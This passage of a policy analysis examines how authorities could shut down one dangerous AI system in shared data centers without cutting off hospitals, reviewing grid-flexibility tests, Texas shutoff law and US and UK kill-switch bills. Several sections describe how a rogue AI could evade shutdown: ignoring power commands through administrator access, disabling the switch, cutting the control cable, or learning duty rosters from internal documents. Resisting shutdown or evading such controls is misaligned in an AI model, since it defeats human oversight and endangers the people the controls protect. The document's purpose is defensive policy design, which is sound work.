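Staff need to practice all of this, and UK legislators have proposed a clause on drills. A paper exercise tests phone numbers and judgment, but staff have to open a real switch to find a mislabeled breaker or a forgotten pump. They can do this one zone at a time, after moving the zone's work elsewhere. Switching off an entire large campus for a drill could disturb the grid. Doug Bryan of Carbon Direct told Roberts that the markets that keep emergency reserves are less prepared for a sudden drop in demand than for the loss of a power plant.

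### AI workloads that slowed down on request

The nearest working example of such labels comes from software that reduces an AI cluster's power use when a utility asks. *Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets* (Colangelo, Coskun and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of the software on a cluster of 256 Nvidia A100 accelerators in an Oracle data center in Phoenix, Arizona. Most of the researchers work for Emerald AI, which makes the software.

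The team gave each job one of four labels. A Flex 0 job could not lose any performance, while Flex 1, 2 and 3 jobs could lose up to 10%, 25% and 50% of their average speed over three to six hours. Real-time inference was Flex 0, and the main training jobs were Flex 3. The software could save power by limiting how much each chip drew, giving a job fewer chips or pausing it. Training jobs saved their progress before a pause.

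Two local utilities wanted the cluster to cut its power use by 25% over 15 minutes, hold that level for three hours and then restore power gradually. It did so on 1 May and 3 May 2025, when demand on each utility's network was at its peak. Colangelo and colleagues ran 33 experiments with 212 jobs in all, and report that every job stayed within the loss its label allowed.

These were planned reductions, and the team had measured in advance how each job responded to less power. A later test in London was closer to an emergency. Williams, Colangelo and colleagues (2026), in *Power-Flexible AI Data Centers*, ran a cluster of 96 newer Nvidia chips for five days without telling the software which jobs would start or finish. When the grid partners sent a surprise request, the cluster cut power use by about 30% within 40 seconds. In other runs it cut power use by 40% in about a minute, or held cuts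 of 10% to 40% for two to ten hours. High-priority jobs kept nearly all their speed.

The tests suggest that software can use labels to spare important work within a minute, at least on the scale of the London cluster. The inference pool in the campus example uses nearly 400 times as much power. The tests are much weaker evidence about stopping a dangerous system, because even the deepest cut left the cluster running at 60% of its power, and a model can still attack other computers at that level.

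The workloads also did not resist the software's commands. In Phoenix, the software sent its commands to helper programs on the same machines as the jobs. An AI system with administrator access to those machines could have ignored or changed the commands, so this arrangement would not count as an independent control path.

The way the team chose which jobs to slow also differed from what an AI emergency requires. One of its methods took power from the most flexible jobs first, and another spread the reduction across all of them. Either was acceptable because a utility needs a certain number of megawatts, regardless of which jobs they come from. In an AI emergency, the stop has to apply entirely to one target, even if its owner has labeled it Flex 0.

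Williams and colleagues also tested moving work between cities. Two Oracle clusters, in Virginia and Chicago, ran the same model and answered artificial requests. When the team limited power in Virginia for three hours, the load balancer sent some of the requests to Chicago. Users in Virginia would have waited about 30 milliseconds longer for an answer to begin. The hospital would benefit because its triage tool could move in the same way. But the load balancer could also move a dangerous customer's requests to Chicago unless the operator blocked them first.

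### Shutoff equipment in Texas

Texas law requires that it be possible to cut off some large electricity users. Utility Dive recounts that during a winter storm in February 2021, millions of households lost power while nearby industrial sites kept running. The legislature responded to concerns like these in 2025 with Senate Bill 6. Inside Climate News' *Texas Grid Operators and Regulators Iron Out New Rules for Data Centers* describes the law as allowing the state's grid operator, ERCOT, to "remotely disconnect" data centers with a so-called kill switch.

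The enacted text, the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6*, is less specific. Utilities must have a protocol for cutting a customer's load when ERCOT has to cut off customers to protect the grid, and must install any equipment this requires before connecting the customer. The text does not specify that the disconnection must be remote, and it requires utilities to coordinate with the customer where feasible. A protocol in which a data center's own staff switch off its machines might therefore comply.

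The shutoff duty covers customers who connect after 31 December 2025 and take their power at transmission voltage, as very large sites do. It exempts natural gas facilities that the state has designated as critical and industrial customers classed as critical loads. Neither exemption mentions data centers that host hospital records. The statute sets no minimum size for the duty, although Utility Dive reports a threshold of 75 MW. That figure applies to the law's connection standards and to a voluntary service that pays large customers to cut their demand with at least 24 hours' notice. The Public Utility Commission of Texas (2025), which regulates the state's utilities, also presented the paid service and the shutoff duty as separate items.

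The connection standards would help an authority by requiring customers to disclose backup generators that can supply at least half of their site's demand. But when power is very short, ERCOT can have these customers either reduce their load or start their generators, and starting the generators would leave the AI running.

Texas is still putting the law into practice. The commission adopted its connection standards on 18 September 2026, after dropping a nonrefundable fee it had proposed in March (DiGangi 2026, *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection*). In July it had adopted related rules to keep data centers connected through grid disturbances (Webb 2026, *Texas approves grid standards to keep data centers online*). Few sites may have the shutoff equipment yet. On 3 August the governor ordered an audit of data centers waiting to connect. ERCOT expected the audit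 to take several months and said it would not let new data centers switch on until it was complete (Mondaq, *Texas Large Load Interconnection Update*). No utility appears to have cut off a data center under the law so far.

Even when the equipment is in place, a utility will use it to reduce demand by a certain amount, without considering which model each site runs. Grid regulators may also have little use for finer distinctions. In a July 2026 Texas case about large loads next to a wind project, the regulator decided that keeping a second load online while cutting the first would undermine the aim of freeing power for the grid, according to Utility Dive. That makes sense in a power shortage, but in an AI emergency the second load could include hospital records that need to stay available.

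Six regional grid operators have proposed terms that differ on when and how to cut off large customers, as Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026) explains. An authority trying to stop one model at campuses in several regions could not assume that each had the same procedure.

### The switch as a target

A remote shutdown switch also gives an attacker a new way to cause an outage. Someone who stole the right credentials could take a hospital offline or demand money not to. If utilities had remote switches for many large sites, an attacker could also threaten the grid. Disconnecting 35 sites of 75 MW at once would remove 2,625 MW of demand, slightly more than the sudden loss that ERCOT thinks could put its system at risk of failure.

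An attacker could also disable the switch, and a rogue AI would have an obvious reason to try. Attackers have already written malware for this kind of equipment. Triton, discovered in 2017, was designed to manipulate the safety systems that shut down dangerous industrial processes.

Mistakes could do as much damage as attacks. If someone entered the wrong target, a shutdown command that spread as fast as the faulty policy change in Google's June 2025 outage could take down every site.

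The simplest protection is local execution, in which the order arrives from outside but only someone at the site can carry it out. An attacker with stolen credentials could send a false order, but would still have to deceive the engineers who check it. Local execution delays a shutdown by a few minutes and requires trained staff at all hours. It also fails if the operator refuses to obey, which is when an authority would most want its own switch. A government could station its own staff at the largest campuses, but hardly at every colocation building that might house a 5 MW target.

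Requiring two people to approve a stop protects against one dishonest employee or one stolen password. It works best when they use separate credentials and check the evidence independently, because two people who trust the same false alarm will make the same mistake. The number of approvals can rise with the harm a mistake would do. Stopping a pool might take two engineers, while cutting power to a building would also need approval from an official. Approval would then take longest for the largest units, so each approver needs a deputy who can act when the approver is unreachable.

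Testing reveals equipment faults, but it can also cause the outage it is meant to prevent, and operators may be tempted to hold fewer drills after some go wrong. A successful drill is also weak evidence that the procedure would work against an opponent who has studied it. An AI system that can read the site's internal documents might find out which engineers are on duty and what a genuine order looks like, so the operator should keep these details off any network the AI can reach.

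The operator also has to decide what the machines should do if they lose contact with the control path. If they stop automatically, an attacker can cause an outage by cutting a cable, but if they keep running, an AI system can escape the remote switch by cutting the same cable, and someone has to go to the building and open the breakers by hand. Separate zones let the operator choose differently for each. The inference pool could stop after ten minutes without contact, while the hospital's records stayed online. The triage tool would stop with the pool, though, so the hospital would have to use its substitute whenever contact was lost for that long.

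## Bills that would require a shutdown capability

The Texas shutoff rules protect the grid, but in 2026 legislators in Washington and London proposed shutdown powers aimed at AI itself. None of these proposals appears to have become law by early December. Some would require companies to build the means to stop small parts of an AI system, while others would mainly let an official order a shutdown.

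An earlier California bill, SB 1047, which the state legislature passed in 2024, would have required developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train to be able to shut them down promptly. When shutting down a model, they would have had to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. Companies that rented out very large amounts of computing power would also have needed a way to shut down everything a customer was using to train or run models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, objecting that it singled out the largest models whether or not anyone used them in high-risk settings.

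On 23 July 2026, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, in the US House of Representatives. The same day, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, a broader bill on frontier developers whose section 8 covers emergency orders. In the Senate, John Kennedy proposed an AI Emergency Button Act, described in Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed a new clause, NC12, for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, set out in UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026).

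| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act, section 8 | AI Emergency Button Act (Anews) | NC12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is bound | Companies that offer a frontier model to others and earn at least $500 million a year from it | Frontier developers, their affiliates, and anyone who knowingly acts with them | Companies that sell advanced models in the US | Data center operators |
| What they must build | Means to stop inference, cut off users, suspend particular accounts or uses, and shut down the system | Nothing | A kill switch | Equipment for obeying a shutdown order, with secure channels and drills |
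| What the government can order | Any of those actions, or another proportionate one | Suspension or restriction of all or part of a model's development or use | Nothing, because the company holds the switch | Shutdown of an AI system or a whole data center |
| Trigger | An incident that has already occurred | A present or impending catastrophic risk | An uncontrollable system | An AI-related compromise of important computer systems that poses a catastrophic risk |
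| Proportionality wording | "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident | None, but the Secretary must lift any part no longer justified by the risk | None reported | None |
| Protection of critical services | Officials consider disruption when writing the rules | None | None reported | None |

None of the three published texts requires anyone to host frontier AI separately from critical services, and neither did SB 1047. Accounts of Kennedy's bill do not mention such a requirement either.

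### What the AI Kill Switch Act would make companies build

The AI Kill Switch Act would give the Secretary of Homeland Security 90 days to write rules for AI shutdown. The rules would require companies to maintain the ability to stop a model's inference, cut off users' access to it, suspend access for one account, user or "use pattern", and shut the system down.

Suspending one account would be enough to stop the agents of the customer using 5 MW on the 200 MW campus. Suspending a use pattern could block one kind of request from every account. That would have been a suitable response in the June dispute over Fable 5, but only once Anthropic had its new classifier. A legal duty to maintain a capability cannot ensure that it works against a technique nobody has seen before.

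None of the four required capabilities applies to anything larger than a single account or use but smaller than the whole model. If someone tampered with one serving pool, a company with only these capabilities might have to withdraw the model everywhere.

The Secretary need only "consider" requiring the finer measures, which are in a separate list. They include slowing the model, giving it less computing power, disabling one of its abilities, and moving operations that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version. Moving operations would help the hospital with the triage tool most. *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), from Congressman Ted Lieu's office, describes the bill as requiring developers to be able to throttle their systems, but throttling is on this optional list.

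The Secretary must also consider whether such measures could disrupt critical infrastructure, but only when writing the rules. Another subsection grants the power to issue an order and requires action proportionate to the incident. An official could comply by showing that the incident was serious, without asking how many hospitals used the model. SB 1047 was better on this point because it called for considering disruption at the time of the shutdown. Congress could fix the problem by requiring the Secretary to choose the measure that would remove the danger while cutting off the fewest critical services.

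A company that received an order would have to tell users as soon as practicable, and as far as practicable, how the order might affect them, but the bill does not require this warning to come before the shutdown. The Secretary would have to verify the shutdown through an audit, system data or an inspection. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, though this would not suspend the order, and it could also go to court. The bill gives no separate right of appeal to a hospital that lost access to the model, and it sets no end date for an order and no test for lifting one.

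### When the Secretary could act

An order under the AI Kill Switch Act requires a "covered incident". This could be interference with a lawful shutdown, concealment by the AI from a monitoring system, or unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage. It could also be a loss of control, which the bill defines broadly enough to include a system that pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend.

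The June order against Fable 5 would probably not have met this test, because researchers had demonstrated a weakness but no such incident had followed. The test is harder to apply to the customer on the example campus. If the customer's agents attack on their own initiative, the Secretary could treat that as a loss of control. If the customer told them to attack, the outcome might depend on whether the customer counts as the system's operator, a term the bill does not define. The company would still need a way to suspend the account, but the Secretary might lack the power to order the suspension.

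The attack on Hugging Face might not qualify either. Broadband Breakfast points out that a covered incident must occur outside structured testing, and that the attack began inside one of OpenAI's tests. The bill excludes red-teaming, which it defines as taking place in a controlled environment, and agents that have reached the open internet are no longer in one. But it also excludes "other structured testing" without defining it. The published text is dated 13 July, a week before OpenAI linked its agents to the attack, which may explain why the bill fits this case poorly.

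### The FRONTIER Act's narrow orders

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce act before any harm occurred. The Secretary would need to find a present or impending risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property losses, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a kind listed in the bill, such as an unsupervised cyberattack, help with a weapon of mass destruction, or a model evading human control.

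An order could be very narrow, applying only to particular people, purposes or channels of access, or only to copies that lack a specified safeguard. On the example campus, the Secretary could suspend the model for everyone except hospitals, or only for agents that run code. In June, the Secretary could have suspended Fable 5 until Anthropic installed a better classifier, if the risk had been grave enough.

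But section 8 doesn't require developers to build anything, so they might be unable to shut down only what an order covers. The FRONTIER Act would allow another order like the one in June, which covered only foreign nationals but led to everyone losing access.

The section does not mention proportionality, but its rules for ending an order would partly serve the same purpose. The Secretary would have to lift any part of an order that could be lifted without leaving an imminent catastrophic risk. Suppose the hospital's triage tool used a separate serving pool with no access to the internet or to tools for running code. The developer could apply to have that pool restored, and the Secretary would have 14 days to decide. The requirement to lift unneeded parts of an order is closer to a necessity test than anything in the AI Kill Switch Act, and it would reward developers who had built separate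 pools. However, the hospital could not apply directly, and 14 days is a long time for an emergency department to go without a tool it relies on.

Orders would also expire. A provisional order, which the Secretary could issue on a preliminary judgment, would last at most 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only after making a new finding of risk.

Section 8 would bind anyone who knows of an order and acts "in concert or participation" with the developer in the activity the order suspends. This might include a cloud provider or landlord that kept the developer's machines running. The maximum civil penalty is $10 million per violation per day, and willful violations could bring up to 10 years in prison. A landlord who faced these penalties and didn't know which racks ran the model might cut power to the whole building. A duty to prepare a narrower switch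 would make that less likely.

The two House bills also conflict. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office describes section 8 of the FRONTIER Act as the only way any federal actor could restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. If Congress passed both bills unchanged, a developer could challenge a Homeland Security order based on that risk. The FRONTIER Act makes an exception for laws that expressly refer to section 8, so adding a short reference to the AI Kill Switch Act would resolve the conflict. The combined bills would also let the government issue section 8's narrow, time-limited orders and require companies to prepare for them.

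### Kennedy's bill and its critics

Kennedy's bill would leave the shutdown decision to the company. The New York Sun's *This Republican Senator Wants AI Labs To Create Their Own ‘Kill Switch’* describes a required mechanism that can slow or halt a company's own agents. Accounts of the bill do not mention switches for individual accounts or serving pools, so a developer could perhaps comply with a single switch for each model.

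Leaving the decision to companies avoids the risk that an official shuts down too much. A developer also knows its own system best and loses revenue whenever it cuts off customers, so it has a reason to stop as little as possible. The same incentive could make it wait too long, and the bill would not help if a company refused to act.

On 16 September, Kennedy asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. Rand Paul, a fellow Republican, objected that Congress should understand the technology better before imposing broad requirements. According to Anews, he warned that an open-ended mandate could reach search engines and medical software, and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into "drug prescription analysis". Paul proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks of superintelligent AI. Kennedy refused, arguing that another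 study could delay action further. Kennedy called his bill imperfect but necessary, according to the New York Sun's *Rand Paul Spikes Kennedy’s Bill To Mandate AI ‘Kill Switches’*.

Paul's objection is weaker against the AI Kill Switch Act, because few makers of medical software earn $500 million a year from a frontier model. Medical software could still stop working if the model it relies on were shut down. A rule requiring developers to prepare a fallback for medical users would protect doctors better than an exemption for medical software.

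Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, made a broader case against precautionary rules in *Permissionless Innovation* (2014), which predates these bills. He argued that governments should generally allow experiments with new technology and deal with problems as they arise. By that reasoning, governments would wait for evidence of serious harm before requiring shutdown switches. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that Lieu wants to act now to prevent AI systems from causing "catastrophic harm".

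Thierer's principle reasonably supports limiting when officials may order a shutdown, and the AI Kill Switch Act already allows such orders only after an incident. The principle is a less persuasive argument against requiring the switches, because operators can't rewire a data hall or divide users among serving pools during an emergency. The cost of preparing is still a fair objection, especially if a rule covered small companies whose models pose little danger.

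### The British proposal for data centers

NC12 would allow regulations giving a minister the power to order the shutdown of a data center or an AI system it makes available. The regulations would have to require operators of data centers used for AI to install the equipment needed to obey a shutdown order, provide secure communication channels and hold regular emergency exercises. An operator that failed to meet these requirements would commit an offense, and the minister could then take powers to close its premises or turn off its systems.

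The regulations would determine whether this produces narrow shutdown units. They could require a switch for each hall or power zone, because an operator that might be ordered to stop one AI system needs a way to stop that system alone. They could also require only one switch per building, which would be cheaper and would satisfy an order to close the whole data center.

The clause does not specify how to choose between the two kinds of order. Large-scale disruption of essential services is one of the dangers that would justify using the powers, but the clause does not require the minister to consider how much disruption the shutdown itself would cause. It also does not require the minister to try anything milder first, although it describes the powers as "last-resort".

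The rules for restarting could add to the harm. Regulations would have to set out the incident reports and safety measures required before a data center could restart. If a minister had closed a shared building, a hospital's servers there might have to stay offline while the operator fixed a problem in the AI hall. The regulations could prevent this by letting the operator reopen one hall at a time.

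NC12 would also require guidance on how planning and licensing authorities could use their existing powers to support the scheme. For example, a planning authority might approve a large AI hall only if it had its own power feed. Although NC12 does not mention separation, such conditions could provide an indirect route to separate hosting, which neither House bill offers.

Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* reports that 11 MPs supported the amendment, including the former Conservative science minister George Freeman, but that the government had not endorsed it. The campaign group ControlAI also backed the amendment, and its chief executive, Andrea Miotti, argued that Britain is not truly sovereign over AI if it cannot "pull the plug" on a threat within its borders.

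### Cases that fall between developers and data centers

Laws that bind only developers can fail when the developer has lost control. If the agents on the example campus had taken over the developer's control plane, an order under the AI Kill Switch Act would go to a company whose commands no longer worked. In a colocation building, the landlord could open the breakers, but the Act would not require the landlord to have a breaker for each group of racks or a record of which racks belong to whom. The Act might cover a cloud provider that sold access to the model, but not a landlord that only rented out space and power.

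A bill that binds only data center operators would leave different cases uncovered. An operator can cut power to a hall, but often cannot suspend one account or block one kind of request. If the target is a single customer using 5 MW, cutting power to the hall could easily stop ten times as much computing as necessary. A British operator also could not withdraw a model from machines in other countries.

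A law that applies only to developers can miss a system entirely, as with the firm in Colgan and colleagues' scenario that leases space for a licensed model. The original developer has no control over the firm's copy, and a mid-sized firm probably earns too little from that copy to fall under the AI Kill Switch Act. Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would extend an order to modified versions of a model, but the firm might argue that it was not acting in concert with the developer. NC12 could cover the building if it were in Britain, whoever owned the model.

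Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, proposed a version that would cover more of these cases (UK Parliament, *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee*, 2026, amendments up to 14 August). His clause would bind both data center operators and "AI providers", meaning anyone who deploys AI systems to a substantial number of people in the UK or to providers of essential services. Both would need shutdown equipment and regular drills, and failing to comply could mean up to two years in prison. The developer could then handle accounts and serving pools while the operator handled halls and power. SB 1047 divided the work similarly two years earlier.

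Even so, the clause would not make the operator and the developer coordinate. The operator needs to know which racks serve the targeted system, and the developer needs to know whether a hospital uses the same racks. A law meant to produce narrow shutdowns would require them to keep a joint record and practice shutdowns together. Clement-Jones' clause also contains no test of proportionality, although he stressed that the power would be a last resort, according to TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*.

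### What became of the proposals

The Commons had not yet considered NC12 as of 3 June, according to Parliament's page for the amendment. It evidently did not add the amendment to the bill, since Clement-Jones proposed nearly the same clause in the Lords that summer. He called the clause a "vital safety net", according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*. Mark Boost, who runs the British cloud company Civo, told ITPro that emergency powers were necessary but that Britain also relied too heavily on foreign technology companies.

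The government chose a milder measure. On 12 October it said it would explore ways to strengthen the bill, and its priorities included protecting hospitals and utilities from AI risks, according to HSF Kramer's *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And The US)* (2026). An amendment followed on 19 October, which Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* says is meant to help the government understand how AI security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. Critics considered even this too broad. Smith (2026) wrote in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that it would give ministers wide discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems.

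The Lords added a clause on AI agents, and MPs debated the bill again in late November. Jack Miller of the AI company HelmGuard writes in *Cyber security* that the clause lets the government gather information when an incident results from a "loss of oversight or control" of an agent. When the MP Chi Onwurah asked the minister for an example of what it would cover, he said he might have to write to her. As Miller describes it, the clause contains no shutdown power, so the proposal from Sobel and Clement-Jones appears to have failed. The bill does provide for national security directions to regulated companies, and a minister might try to use one to order a shutdown, but the company would have only the switches it had already chosen to build.

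The day before Kennedy's attempt, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that senators expected none of their AI bills to move. Paul's objection left the bill without a quick route to a vote, but did not formally defeat it. In the House, the AI Kill Switch Act was still in the Homeland Security Committee on 26 November. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the FRONTIER Act is before the Energy and Commerce Committee and that the science committee is also due to consider parts of it.

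Lieu said in November that Congress could pass his bill before its session ended. If it doesn't, the bill will lapse in early January and he will have to introduce it again. His position will be stronger in the next Congress, because Democrats won both chambers in November (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*) and he will chair the House Democratic caucus. But President Trump can still veto bills, and Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) warns that divided government makes the scope and timing of any AI law uncertain.

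As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Lieu opposes federal rules that prevent states from going further. On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a revised version that would let states keep more protective laws, though Broadband Breakfast reported a week later that the new bill text had not appeared. Neither version seems to prevent a state from requiring shutdown switches, since these fall outside the three areas. California could therefore enact a bill like SB 1047 if its governor were willing to sign it.

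## Whether separation is commercially realistic

None of the published bills would require separation, so for now it depends on whether companies find it worthwhile. For training, they mostly do, for cost reasons unrelated to emergencies. Separation is harder to justify for inference, because a separate pool for hospitals would tie up some of a provider's most expensive machines.

### Sites that hold little but AI

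Epoch AI is a research institute that studies satellite images and permits. Its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, first, with about 1,037 MW of computing equipment. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Tennessee has about 946 MW, and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, has about 824 MW. For comparison, the city of San Diego uses about 800 MW on average.

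Epoch AI also lists each site's users. Five sites held the record for computing capacity at some point between August 2024 and May 2026, and their only listed users are Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta and Google DeepMind. New Carlisle's only listed user is Anthropic.

The list is biased toward this result because it includes only AI data centers. In September it covered 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, and smaller sites are harder to find. Some entries, such as those for the landlords STACK Infrastructure and Vantage, list no user. Microsoft could be running almost anything at the sites it uses. Epoch AI warns that one site may run many workloads or serve several users.

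Operators' accounts support the same conclusion, though. Microsoft's *Inside the world's most powerful AI datacenter* contrasts the company's Fairwater site in Wisconsin with ordinary cloud data centers, which host websites, email and business applications. Fairwater connects hundreds of thousands of Nvidia accelerators in a single network so that they can work as one machine. Racks at a sister site in Atlanta draw about 140 kilowatts each and are liquid-cooled, according to Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025). Hosting a hospital's systems in part of such a building would make little engineering sense.

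Backup power gives companies another reason to keep AI training separate from critical services. Microsoft chose a site in Atlanta with very reliable grid power and left out generators, UPS units and duplicate power feeds for the accelerators. It says the site can achieve 99.99% availability at the cost that normally buys 99.9%. That still allows about 53 minutes a year without power. A training run can resume from its last checkpoint after an outage, but a hospital's records system needs the equipment Microsoft left out. An owner who put both in one building would have to buy backup power that the accelerators don't need or install two separate power systems.

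This also makes a grid cut more useful than the Virginia events suggest, because the accelerators in Atlanta would probably stop soon after the grid supply did. The site's energy storage, which smooths out fluctuations, might keep them going briefly. If other companies copy the design, their AI-only sites will be easier to stop without the operator's cooperation.

### Models in the general cloud

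Fairwater handles inference as well as training, so an AI-only site can serve the public. But many customers reach frontier models through general clouds. In October 2025, Microsoft (2025) told investors that it offered OpenAI's GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 on its Azure cloud, through a platform with 80,000 customers. One of them, OpenEvidence, used it to build an assistant that gives doctors medical information. Microsoft's Dragon Copilot helped document over 17 million patient encounters in three months. By the next quarter, running OpenAI's models for Copilot products was among Microsoft's highest-volume workloads.

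Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in October that the company was building a "fungible fleet", meaning one whose capacity it can switch between uses such as training, inference, databases and streaming. A provider that can offer each machine to whichever customer wants it next will have fewer idle machines, and a rule reserving some of them for hospitals would reduce that advantage.

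It is less clear how often this puts frontier AI in the same building as a hospital's records. Databases run mainly on ordinary processors and frontier models on accelerators, so not every machine can do every job. Nadella was also describing Microsoft's fleet as a whole. The company's cloud has more than 400 data centers, and some may hold both kinds of work and others only one.

Moving capacity freely causes a different problem at sites that hold only AI. Microsoft has linked its Atlanta and Wisconsin sites with a dedicated fiber network so that it can allocate AI work across them. An authority could close the Atlanta site without disrupting critical services such as medical records, but the target's work might continue in Wisconsin. An effective shutdown may therefore have to include both sites.

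### What separation costs in spare capacity

Every operator keeps spare capacity for busy periods, and two services need more of it if they run separately than if they share it. For example, two services might each need 100 MW on average, with a standard deviation (a measure of how much demand typically varies) of 20 MW. Their demands are independent, and the operator keeps a reserve of two standard deviations.

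apart = 2 × (100 + 2 × 20) = 280 MW

pooled = 200 + 2 × √(20² + 20²) ≈ 257 MW

The pooled reserve is smaller because a busy hour for one service often falls in a quiet hour for the other. Separation therefore needs about 23 MW more, an increase of 9%. The penalty changes a great deal with the assumptions:

| What the operator separates | Capacity apart | Capacity pooled | Extra capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
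| Two 100 MW services with independent demand | 280 MW | 257 MW | 9% |
| The same services, if they always peak together | 280 MW | 280 MW | 0% |
| A 100 MW training cluster that varies by only 2 MW, and a 100 MW hosting service | 244 MW | 240 MW | 2% |
| A 10 MW pool for critical users (standard deviation 4 MW), from a 200 MW inference fleet | 264 MW | 257 MW | 3% |
| Ten equal pools with independent demand, from the same fleet | 379 MW | 257 MW | 48% |

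Training clusters resemble the third row because their owners try to run them at close to full capacity around the clock. They do so, according to IFP, because building a cluster costs far more than powering it. A data center with Nvidia's H100 accelerators cost about $45,000 per accelerator to build, or $11,250 a year over four years, while the electricity cost only about 5% as much.

Even 2% is probably too high an estimate of the cost of moving a training cluster away from ordinary hosting. The two already use different machines, and a hospital's database cannot run on an idle accelerator when demand peaks, so each service has its own spare machines whether or not they share a building. Separating them only removes the chance to share spare power and cooling equipment.

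Splitting an inference fleet costs more, because any accelerator in it could otherwise serve any user. The pool for critical users in the fourth row adds only 3% to the whole fleet, but that is 7.4 MW of extra capacity for users who need 10 MW on average. If each accelerator accounts for 1.5 kW, including its share of the rest of the server, the pool needs about 5,000 extra accelerators. At IFP's H100 prices, they would cost about $56 million a year. The hospitals are unlikely to pay that without help, but the provider could spread the cost over all its customers and barely change its prices.

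That sum pays for reserve capacity during busy hours but doesn't protect against losing the site. Full fault tolerance requires duplicating the entire system, including the AI hardware, according to *Securing the Stack* (2026), a report on protecting American data centers by the American Security Project, a think tank. By that standard, the 18 MW pool would need another 18 MW at a different site.

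A provider could recover much of the cost by renting idle machines in the pool to other customers and taking them back when hospitals needed them. But if a dangerous agent had run on those machines, officials could no longer assume that the pool was safe to leave running. The provider would do better to use idle machines only for work that needs no internet access, such as summarizing the hospitals' own documents overnight.

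Shortages make idle machines even more expensive, because the provider loses sales on top of what it paid for the machines. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, says in CRN's *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* that the company has been short of infrastructure for many quarters and had wrongly expected to catch up. A company in that position is unlikely to set accelerators aside for an emergency unless a customer or a regulator insists.

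### Customers who already pay for separation

Governments and regulated companies insist on separation, and providers charge them extra for it. AWS's European Sovereign Cloud, a separate partition for Europe, became generally available in January 2026. AWS estimated that customers would pay 10–15% more than in its Frankfurt region, according to *AWS European Sovereign Cloud Debuts with Independent EU Infrastructure* (Patience, 2026). Patience adds that customers pay a similar premium for AWS's FedRAMP-compliant cloud (FedRAMP is the US government's security program for cloud services) and for comparable services from its competitors.

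tecRacer's *AWS European Sovereign Cloud (ESC)* (2026), by a consultancy that works with AWS, compared six services and found each about 15% dearer than in Frankfurt. A database server, for instance, cost $1,660 instead of $1,444. A smaller comparison on european.cloud found the sovereign cloud slightly cheaper, and its author could not explain the difference. Currency might. AWS prices the sovereign cloud in euros, and the euro figures in tecRacer's table are about 1% lower than the dollar figures for Frankfurt. Anyone who compared the numbers without converting them would conclude that the sovereign cloud was a bargain.

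A premium of 10–15% would add €100,000 to €150,000 to a hospital group's €1 million hosting bill. The premium pays for much more than spare machines, because AWS also had to duplicate its control plane and staff the sovereign cloud with EU residents. Patience puts the investment at €7.8 billion. Few companies could spend that much on a separate cloud, so a rule requiring complete partitions might leave hospitals with only two or three suppliers.

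Customers signed up, including ITZBund, which provides IT to the German federal government, and the insurer Swiss Life Germany. Microsoft and Oracle sell competing services, and Microsoft said in October 2025 that Azure customers in 33 countries were developing cloud and AI capabilities within their own borders.

However, these customers are buying protection from foreign governments, especially the United States, whose law can compel American providers to hand over data stored abroad. Their willingness to pay is good evidence that separation sells when law or national security demands it, but weak evidence that a hospital would pay to avoid being cut off when an authority closes the AI hall next door. Most hospital managers have probably not considered that risk.

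A sovereign cloud also does not keep AI out. In January, AWS's European sovereign cloud offered no GPUs, and its main AI service had only two models, both Amazon's own, so the cloud ran little that an authority would want to stop. tecRacer expected AWS to fill such early gaps quickly. Once customers can run frontier models there, hospitals could again share buildings with frontier AI, in a cloud that both groups of customers chose for its separation.

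### Distance, small countries and old buildings

Separate power and cooling require separate buildings, but these can be in the same city, so distance is a weaker objection than it first appears. Light travels a kilometer of fiber in about five microseconds, so putting the AI ten kilometers away adds about a tenth of a millisecond to a round trip. A nurse using the triage tool would not notice even the delay that Williams and colleagues measured from Virginia to Chicago. Software that goes back and forth between a database and a model hundreds of times for one answer might slow down badly between Virginia and Chicago, but not over ten kilometers.

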